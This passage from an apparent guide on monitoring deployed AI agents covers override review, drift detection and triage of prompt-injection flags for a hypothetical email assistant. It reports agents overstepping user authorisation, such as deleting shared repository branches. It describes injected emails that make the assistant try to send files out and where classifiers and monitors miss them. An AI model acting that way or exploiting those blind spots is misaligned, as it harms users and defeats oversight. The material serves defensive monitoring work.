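Individual overrides are much more useful than the total count, because each one can reveal a real case that the company would not have thought to invent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 such cases, taken from sessions in which an employee denied a dangerous action or someone flagged it afterwards. In all of them, the agent was "overeager", meaning it was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In a similar incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository.

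Anthropic used the 52 cases to test the classifier behind auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so persuasive justifications and planted instructions can't reach it directly. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

| Test data | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
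|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is three times the miss rate on the synthetic attempts, but the two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap does not show that synthetic tests are always easier.

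A 17% miss rate in 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). The published rates may be averages over several runs, since the first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, but repeating the test on the same cases would not narrow this interval much. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to narrow the uncertainty to five percentage points either way.

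The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of dangerous actions, but they aren't, because a case could enter the set only if somebody noticed it. In the tester experiment, the classifier missed 11% of all the dangerous commands but only 4% (6 of 143) of those that testers rejected. A test set made up solely of human rejections would therefore have understated the classifier's miss rate by more than half. Anthropic also included actions flagged afterwards, which should reduce this bias but can't capture actions that nobody noticed.

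Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should see, so the 17% is more likely to be too low than too high for new cases. The 17% also isn't a miss rate for attacks, because none of the cases was selected as a prompt injection. The email company would need a separate set of confirmed injections to measure that.

Although the set is small and biased, Anthropic used it to learn why its classifier fails. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Even so, examining the misses identified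 a much more specific problem than a rise in overrides would have.

Automated approval will change where such cases come from. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. A company that makes the same switch will lose most of its human rejections, because users can't deny prompts they no longer see. It will have to find its cases in the classifier's blocks, users' interruptions and later review.

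### What hospitals learned from overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for more than two decades. Their prescribing software warns physicians about problems such as dangerous drug interactions, and the physician can accept the warning or override it. The usual worry is that physicians override too often, while the worry with AI agents is that people approve too often. In both cases, people see many prompts, few of which matter.

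Override rates in hospitals vary so widely that the rate alone means little. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert. It was at least 63.4% for drug allergies but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. A high override rate can mean that physicians are sensibly ignoring useless alerts or that they are ignoring important ones. All five studies that examined harm to patients found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

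Researchers tell the two apart by comparing the physician's stated reason with the patient's record. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices. The software required physicians who overrode a serious alert to choose one of five reasons, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 physicians and other prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% appropriate. That figure may not hold for prescribers who override alerts less often.

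They then checked whether the prescribers had done what they said they would, using a written criterion for each reason. A promise to monitor a patient on lithium, for example, required a blood test within 12 weeks. Of the 121 appropriate overrides that gave "will monitor" as the reason, only 43 (35.5%) were followed by the monitoring. The prescribers may have chosen that reason because they intended to monitor the patient, or just because it was the quickest way past the screen.

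Requiring people to explain their overrides does not solve this. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that 37.7% of overrides in their Saudi hospital data had no stated reason, and that 68% of the free-text reasons consisted of meaningless characters. Voluntary comments can be more informative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert, the most common coded reasons were promises to act later, such as by repeating the measurement. The free-text comments revealed other problems, including physicians who thought a colleague should make the decision.

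Accepted alerts need checking too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department, 200 logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. In many of the accepted cases, physicians withdrew the prescription when the alert appeared but entered the same one again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides gave an override rate of 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in the team's earlier study, which relied on logs. Some of the difference comes from the choice of 20 frequently overridden medications and from a change in the alert software.

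Park and colleagues also judged the alert and the physician's response separately. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically appropriate, and physicians responded wrongly to 15 of those. They still responded appropriately in 92.4% of all cases, mostly by ignoring inappropriate alerts, so the overall rate hid how often they mishandled the appropriate ones. Whether the log recorded an alert as overridden or accepted did not help identify the appropriate alerts, which made up 7.0% of overridden alerts and 7.7% of accepted ones.

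These judgements are uncertain. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reported values ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues got 0.47 for whether the alert was appropriate and only 0.28 for whether the physician's response was, perhaps because their software didn't prompt physicians to give a reason.

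### The dispute over disengagement counts

In California, a count of overrides became a public measure of safety for self-driving cars. For years, companies testing these cars had to report every disengagement, meaning every switch out of autonomous mode, along with the miles they had driven. The state's motor vehicle regulator recorded more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

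Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, called the reports critical to understanding the technology and expected a standard form to make companies easier to compare. The R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted* quotes opponents who dismissed the data as "garbage in, garbage out". *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of the 2017–2021 reports that found them repetitive and often lacking enough detail to reconstruct what had happened.

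Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why such counts cannot rank companies. Disengagements don't directly measure danger. Companies also drive different distances, on different roads and in different weather, and they differ in what they record. Dividing by miles corrects only for distance, so a cautious company whose drivers take over early on difficult streets can still look worse than a careless one on empty roads.

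The California DMV has now dropped disengagement reporting, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure that prevents the car from driving reliably. They no longer have to report precautionary or routine takeovers. Under the new rules, the DMV also collects data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

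The change makes sense for a regulator that wants comparable figures, but a security team should be wary of copying it. An employee who cancels a message because something "felt off" is making a precautionary takeover, and the cancellation may be the only trace of an injection. Under California's new definition, somebody must first decide that the system failed, which took an analyst two days in the payroll case. The email company should keep every override for investigation and avoid using the total as a score. If managers reward departments for low override counts, staff can lower the count by approving everything. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues ran raised the same concern under the name Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it.

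### A reason code and a later review

The email company can combine these lessons in one procedure. When an employee rejects an action, the screen offers three buttons, "changed my mind", "assistant made a mistake" and "looks suspicious", with an optional comment box and a way to skip the question. Habit isn't on the list because hardly anyone would choose it, but a reviewer can infer it from a run of identical decisions.

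The code determines how soon an analyst reads each rejection. The analyst reads every "looks suspicious" case the same day, then the other rejections that involved a risky action, such as sending a file outside the company, and then the rest as time allows. Reading all 300 monthly rejections would take 25 hours at five minutes each. In the example above, the analyst would find one or two dangerous cases, about one per 220 rejections. Approvals would contain about one per 1,100, so rejections are the better place to start. But eight or nine of the ten dangerous prompts are among the approvals, so the company should also review a random sample of approvals.

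The reviewer needs written criteria, as Slight and colleagues had. The criterion for "Assistant made a mistake" might be a visible mismatch between the request and the draft. If the assistant chose an outside recipient whom the employee had never mentioned, the reviewer should look for an injection, even though the employee saw only an error. The reviewer should also check whether the employee sent the rejected message by hand within the next 48 hours, which would suggest that the rejection had little to do with danger. A second person independently reviews some cases so that the company can calculate kappa.

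For each case, the reviewer judges whether the action was dangerous and whether the employee's decision was right given what the screen showed. An employee who approves a dangerous action after seeing only "run setup.py" has made a reasonable decision on bad information, and the remedy is a more informative approval prompt. If the screen showed the payroll file and a stranger's address, the more likely problem is inattention, and another warning may make that worse.

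Clusters of rejections often point to a faulty prompt. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that appeared whenever a physician opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Physicians had good reason to override it, and the fix was to change when it appeared. If 60 of the email company's 300 rejections came from a calendar prompt that appeared before the employee had picked a date, correcting that prompt would remove a fifth of the rejections and leave staff more attention for the rest.

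The company can also ask for more informative decisions than yes or no. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who then changes the details of an action before it runs. If an employee replaces an outside address with a colleague's, the reviewer can see which part of the message was wrong.

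## Reading drift alerts

A drift alert comes from a statistic computed over thousands of actions, while an override comes from a person who looked at one. Suppose the email company learns from a drift alert that the emails its assistant read last week were unusually long compared with those from March. The cause could be a phishing campaign, a new customer who writes long emails, or a bug in the software that counts words.

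### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring, distinguishes three kinds of drift. The examples here are from the email company.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Visible without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | The mix of inputs | More emails arrive in Portuguese | Yes |
| Prediction drift | The mix of the system's outputs | The guardrail flags 0.67% of actions instead of 0.50% | Yes |
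| Concept drift | The correct answer for a given input | A supplier's routine request to update its bank details is now fraudulent, because a criminal controls the mailbox | No |

In the bank-details example, the wording and the sender haven't changed, so the guardrail gives the same score. Someone has to phone the supplier to find out that the right answer has changed. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, describes concept drift as harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the inputs alone. Prediction drift is easy to see, but it is as ambiguous as April's rise in flags.

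Some detectors track a model's mistakes directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) detects a rise in the error rate, and its variant EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors. Both need a steady supply of correct labels, which the company rarely has. Even with those labels, the number of alerts is a poor measure of harm. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) ran several such detectors on models that identify network intrusions. EDDM raised more alerts than the others on the same data, and in the two pairs of models they plotted, the model with more alerts had higher and steadier accuracy.

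A company that has labels for only some of its data can have a language model label the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model that began to receive harder questions partway through. Combining the existing labels with the language model's labels shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the error. The gain may be smaller for attacks, because the labelling model may also mislabel an email that gets past the guardrail.

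### What common detectors compute

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model. The analyst sorts the data into bins and compares the share in each bin between two periods:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i, pᵢ is the recent share, and ln is the natural logarithm. These are invented figures for the company's long emails:

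| Email length | March (q) | Last week (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 100–499 words | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| 500–1,999 words | 19% | 20% | 0.001 |
| 2,000 words or more | 1% | 5% | 0.064 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.070 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Very long emails have become five times as common, yet the index is still in the range for no substantial change. If March had contained no very long emails, the index would have been infinite, a problem that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each period with the average of the two, so the result cannot exceed a fixed maximum. *An Information-Theoretic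 Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that it is also less sensitive to change.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. When nothing has changed and the reference period contains many items, chance alone produces an average PSI of about the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of recent items. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 emails but 0.0018 for 5,000. Fixed thresholds therefore lead to action too often with small samples and too rarely with large ones, as *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) found.

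The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible length, it compares the share of emails up to that length in the two periods, then takes the largest gap. In the table, the largest gap at any row boundary is 0.05, at 500 words, where the share of shorter emails fell from 80% in March to 75% last week. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed a threshold that chance alone would cross 5% of the time. That threshold is about 0.061 with 1,000 emails from each period and 0.019 with 10,000, so the test would flag a gap of 0.05 only in the larger sample. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a group's share moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The KS test decisively rejects stability (a p-value of 0.15%), although few practitioners would care about the change.

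Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares items that consist of many numbers each. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. A common one is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the items and σ sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for distant ones.
2. Average the similarity over all pairs within March, all pairs within last week, and all pairs with one item from each. The usual estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out, leaves out each item's similarity to itself.
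3. Add the two within-period averages and subtract twice the between-period average. If they are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.10 = 0.08. With no drift, it would be close to zero.
4. Pool the items, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute. After many repetitions, raise an alert if fewer than 5% of the random splits gave a value as high as 0.08.

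MMD can detect changes in how several numbers vary together, but it isn't always better than running a separate KS test on each number. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detectors on images and found that separate KS tests, with a correction for the number of tests, did about as well.

### Turning text into numbers

To run these tests on emails, the company first converts each email into an embedding, the kind of number list that Clio uses to group conversations. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a simple version for a model's responses. An embedding model turns each text into 384 numbers. The software averages the embeddings of normal texts to get a central point, then measures each new text's cosine distance from that point (1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two). It then expresses that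 distance in standard deviations from the average distance for normal texts. The company could run a KS test on a week's distances, or MMD on the full embeddings.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses cosine distance to flag individual prompts that contain injections. Despite its name, the method doesn't show whether this month's traffic differs from last month's.

Drift alerts based on embeddings are hard to interpret, because an analyst can't tell what a change in the 212th of 384 numbers means. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) presents ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system that labels each request along 21 readable dimensions, such as its purpose, subject and formality. A language model assigns most of the labels, and the system compares their distributions using a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon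 divergence. An analyst can then see, for example, that requests about invoices have doubled. Microsoft built ProxyDrift to keep its test sets in line with real use of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The paper doesn't test it on attacks.

### How many alarms to expect when nothing has changed

Suppose the company tracks 50 features, such as email length, language and time of day, and tests each one daily at the 5% level. On a quiet day, each test has a 95% chance of staying silent. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

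1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If 50 features are each tested once a day with a 0.05 false alarm rate, the expected number of alarms over 30 quiet days is 50 × 30 × 0.05 = 75. Real features are related (long emails take longer to process, for example), so their alarms arrive together. This lowers the 92% chance of at least one alarm on a given day, but the expected total remains 75.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 features, each one is tested at 0.05 / 50 = 0.1%, and the expected number of false alarms in 30 days falls to 1.5. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. For a typical test statistic with a bell-shaped distribution, if the uncorrected test detects a shift on 80% of days, the corrected test would detect it on only about 31%.

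The company could also keep the 5% level but wait for the same feature to raise an alarm two days in a row. If the days are independent, this produces about 3.6 false alerts a month (50 features × 29 pairs of days × 0.05²), but it delays the detection of even an obvious attack by a day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this trade-off between false alarms and delay. The company should therefore set its thresholds based on how many alerts its analysts can investigate properly and how much delay it can accept.

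### A test of five detectors

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, July 2026) measured false alarms and detection delays on Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that any alarm was false. To measure delays, Singh gradually raised the age feature by up to 20 years over ten days in separate runs. Each result is averaged over five runs.

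Besides PSI, KS and MMD, Singh tested least-squares density difference (LSDD) and adversarial validation. LSDD directly estimates the difference between two probability distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift | Days to first detection |
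|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% | 3.6 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | Never |

The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 records, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on no days with batches of 300 or more. Chance explains much of this difference. Singh used ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, and with ten bins, batches of 50 records produce an average PSI of 0.18 even when there is no drift. For the smallest shift, which was five years, PSI detected 40% of drift days and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test detected 30%. Which test ranks higher therefore depends on the size of the shift as well as how many false alarms a company will accept.

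The study is less informative about repeated testing. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about 15 of 30 quiet days, but KS raised alarms on fewer than one. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results are identical with and without it. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction in the "standard" runs. The paper also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036.

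This evidence is also too weak to justify dropping MMD. Singh shifted one feature out of 14 and left the kernel at its default settings, whereas a change in email topics would shift many numbers in an embedding at once. A single table of census records also lacks the variation caused by weekends, product launches and attackers, so real quiet periods will probably produce more alarms than Singh's did. The company can better estimate how many to expect by running its own detectors on past months in which it found nothing wrong.

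### Diagnosing an alert

Research offers little guidance on what to do after an alert. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of those evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The following order is reasonable, mainly because it starts with the checks that take the least effort.

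1. Look for a software or data fault. If an update stops removing quoted replies, every email becomes longer overnight. Passing an old email through the current software and comparing the result with the stored record will reveal this. Naveed and colleagues found that no source covered a whole production system, so the analyst may have to ask several teams. Sometimes the software works but the measurement has changed its meaning. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that counts recent enquiries. When a new lender checks every potential customer for marketing purposes, they all look riskier, though none of them is.

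2. Look for a change to the product or model. The version fields in the event record show whether the model, guardrail or policy changed on the day the drift began. A change of model can matter even if the emails stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that read a language model's embeddings. An update to the model can alter the embeddings of identical text, so a classifier trained on the old ones may fail.

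3. Look for a new group of users. The analyst recomputes the statistic without accounts created since the reference period. If the alert disappears, the new accounts explain it. An attack can still coincide with a new office or a product launch, so it is worth checking what remains.

4. Look for concentration in a few accounts or sources. Ordinary changes tend to involve many people, while a campaign may come from a handful of senders or target a single department. To find the emails behind an alert, the analyst can use a method that Rabanser and colleagues tested on images. They trained a classifier to distinguish new data from old, then inspected the items it most confidently identified as new. Checking the monitored model's answers on those items also showed whether a shift was harmful. In one test, photographs of objects from unfamiliar angles set off the detector but did not reduce the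 model's accuracy.

5. Look at scores near the decision boundary, the point at which the guardrail's verdict changes. The payroll email, for example, fell just short of the threshold of 0.80. An attacker who keeps rewording a message until it gets through may well end up just below the threshold, so a rise in scores between 0.70 and 0.80 deserves attention.

6. Look for other signals at the same time. Flags, complaints or "looks suspicious" rejections that involve the same senders make an attack much more likely. Related signals may share a cause, however. If a faulty update produces both the drift and a burst of flags, the flags are not independent evidence of an attack.

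### One benign alert and one hostile one

In an invented example, the share of emails in Portuguese rises from 1% to 12% in a week. The PSI for language is 0.29, a substantial change. The software is working and no version has changed, but the company has just opened a Lisbon office with 140 staff. When their accounts are excluded, the share returns to 1%. The Portuguese emails come from hundreds of senders, and they score just below the threshold no more often than usual. An analyst reads 200 of them at random and finds no attack.

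The cause is harmless, but the guardrail may still be weaker in Portuguese. The analyst translates 50 known injections into Portuguese and finds that the guardrail catches only 31 of them, compared with 44 of the English originals. The company should fix this weakness before an attacker finds it. It should also add the new office's emails to the reference data, or the same alert will return every week. It should add them only after this check, because unexamined emails could include an attack that the detector would then treat as normal.

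The second alert comes from a narrower monitor. The assistant reads about 10,000 emails a day from outside the company, and about 20 of them normally score between 0.70 and 0.80. One Thursday, 54 do. If emails arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A PSI that compared this score band with everything else would be 0.003 and would raise no alert.

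The analyst finds no fault, new version or new office to explain the alert. But 31 of the 54 emails come from three domains from which the company has never received email before, and all 31 went to the payroll and accounts departments. Two employees had rejected drafts that afternoon and marked them "looks suspicious". The analyst opens the emails, finds the same hidden instruction in different wording, and confirms in an isolated copy of the assistant that the instruction can make the assistant try to send files out. The company blocks the three domains and searches its records for earlier emails from them.

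### Why an attack may cause no drift

Most attacks are too rare to noticeably shift a statistic computed over all traffic. Even if the email company's 100 attacks in a million actions looked nothing like ordinary activity, they could create a gap of at most 0.0001 in a KS test. When the test compares two months of a million actions each, a gap must be about 0.0019, or 19 times larger, to be significant at the 5% level.

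Experiments show the same problem at much higher rates. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studies panels of language models in which a member can turn hostile. When a tenth of the data came from after the change, the drift statistic was 0.036, barely above the 0.033 that arose by chance. The statistic reached 0.074 when the share was a fifth.

An attack can also be common and look ordinary. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that detects toxic comments and measured global drift from short sequences of letters. On later comments from the same source, global drift was 0.08, far below the alert threshold of 0.30, but missed toxic comments as a share of all comments rose by 1.2 percentage points. None of the monitors that worked without human labels raised an alert. On a second dataset, which included hate speech written to fool classifiers, that share rose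 by 13.1 points. Global drift was 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have triggered an alert. The classifier's uncertainty did rise enough to trigger one without labels. Monitoring uncertainty is therefore worthwhile, but it won't reveal attacks that the guardrail confidently misjudges.

Drift alerts also depend on which period the company uses for comparison. If it already faced 100 attacks a month in March, the same rate in April is no change. If it compares each week only with the week before, a slowly growing campaign may never trigger an alert. Michel and colleagues address this by measuring how far a feature has moved from its starting point as well as from one period to the next. A determined attacker can also exploit the detector, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their methods do not defend against worst-case attacks.

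The company is more likely to detect an attack if it monitors small categories of action that an attacker would need. If the assistant normally sends files to first-time outside recipients 200 times a month, thirty successful injections would raise that to 230, about two standard deviations above normal. The same thirty would be too few to notice among a million actions of all kinds. But each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company should choose a few where a successful attack would do the most damage.

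## Sorting flagged inputs into attacks and false alarms

The analyst who found the 31 hostile emails had good leads, because the unfamiliar domains and the two employees' rejections pointed to the same messages. But an ordinary flag comes with little more than a score, and most flags are false alarms.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the guardrail flags 90% of real attacks and 0.5% of harmless actions. A month at the email company then looks like this:

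| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 / 5,090, or 1.8%, so about one flag in 57 is a real attack. The general formula is

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

Improving sensitivity barely raises precision, which would be only 2.0% even if the guardrail caught all 100 attacks. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 3.5%. For half the flags to be real attacks, the guardrail could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

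The company doesn't know how many attacks it receives, so the 1.8% is uncertain too. With 10 attacks a month, precision would be 0.2%, and with 1,000 it would be 15%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of attack rates. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. For example, if 60 of the company's 100 monthly attacks try to send something outside the company, and the assistant takes 20,000 such actions a month, checking only those actions with the same error rates would produce 54 true flags and about 100 false ones. Precision would rise to 35%, but the company would have to catch the other 40 attacks some other way.

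Published test results rarely reflect these conditions. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. When they assumed a 2% attack rate, one of their own detectors had a precision of 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision also varied with the type of harmless session, from 11.7% when all were ordinary to 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows the attack rate and the kind of harmless items used in the test.

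### What a second detector adds

The company could run a second, slower detector on only the 5,090 flagged actions. If it keeps 90% of the attacks and dismisses 90% of the harmless actions, 81 attacks and 500 false alarms remain, a precision of 14%. Analysts then have about a ninth as many flags to read, but overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, and the ten attacks that the guardrail missed never reach the second detector.

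The loss can be much larger. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had a language model review alerts from simulated intrusions into a large company's systems. The model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. At those rates, the email company would keep 50 to 62 of its 90 flagged attacks. Canale then limited the model's decisions by sending high-risk alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated runs, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four attacks in three further runs.

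The calculation also assumes that the second detector's mistakes are independent of the guardrail's. But the 5,000 harmless actions it receives already looked suspicious to the guardrail, and they may look suspicious to the second detector for the same reason. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors of different designs, each of which flagged about 5% or less of ordinary harmless text. The same detectors flagged between 31% and 46% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that touched on subjects such as security or system prompts. If the email company's second detector kept 40% of the false alarms instead of 10%, precision would fall from 14% to 3.9%.

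Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. The best of the three detectors scored about a third of a larger set of 1,472 harmless prompts above 0.9. Shire and Kim retrained it with 419 harmless examples written to resemble attacks. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on other purpose-written prompts but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections. The company should therefore collect its own false alarms, such as the IT department's newsletter about phishing, and test both detectors on them.

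When two detectors read all traffic and either can raise a flag, shared blind spots also make them miss more attacks than they would if their errors were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such pairs on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models that each missed 10.5% of the actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Pairing models from different vendors brought no clear improvement. A set of fixed rules paired with a language model missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

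This is a good reason to combine detectors that work in different ways, but the rules alone missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Yang's test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the detectors. The company should measure the pair's combined miss rate on its own confirmed attacks rather than multiply the two published miss rates.

### Google's scan of the public web

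Google faced the same sorting problem on a much larger scale when it searched the public web for prompt injections, and it published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The search had three stages:

1. Software looked for phrases that often occur in injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place.
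3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the initial matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. The quoted text can be identical to a real attack, so telling them apart requires reading the surrounding page.

Many of the real injections were not malicious. Google found pranks, guidance meant to improve AI summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to make an agent delete the user's files. Google found little sophistication in either group and thought the destructive injections were unlikely to succeed.

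In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in about half of the October 2025 archive and two other sources. They confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches as injections. Of these, 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse, 3,096 were meant to identify bots, and only 13 were meant to extract data.

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is evidence that people are putting more malicious instructions on public web pages, at least of the kinds the scan recognises. The strength of this evidence depends on the counts, which Google did not publish. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but chance could explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 only if a few websites had copied the same text onto hundreds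 of pages.

The scan covered pages, not the agents that read them, so the 32% rise doesn't show that attacks on working systems increased by that much. An injection has no effect if no agent visits the page, and an agent that does visit may not follow it. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of their injections to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text. An agent with access to email and files might behave differently.

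The scan may also understate the problem. Common Crawl leaves out private email, the email company's main concern, and most social media. The scan would miss attackers who switch to unfamiliar wording.

### A triage procedure

Triage means sorting flags by what they are and how urgently they need attention. The company can handle its 5,090 flags in four steps.

**1. Removing duplicates.** One newsletter sent to 1,400 employees can produce 1,400 flags. Software can convert each text to lower case, remove punctuation and replace numbers with a placeholder, then merge identical texts. It should record the number of copies and the recipients, because the company will need both if the text turns out to be an attack.

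**2. Grouping what remains into techniques and campaigns.** A technique is a method, such as hiding an instruction in white text. A campaign is a set of attempts that seem to come from the same attacker because they share senders, timing or goals. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections whose wording largely overlapped and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the 15,387. Shared wording is weak evidence of a shared author, since anyone can copy a published example. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint took shared wording as a sign of organised tooling, although it found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

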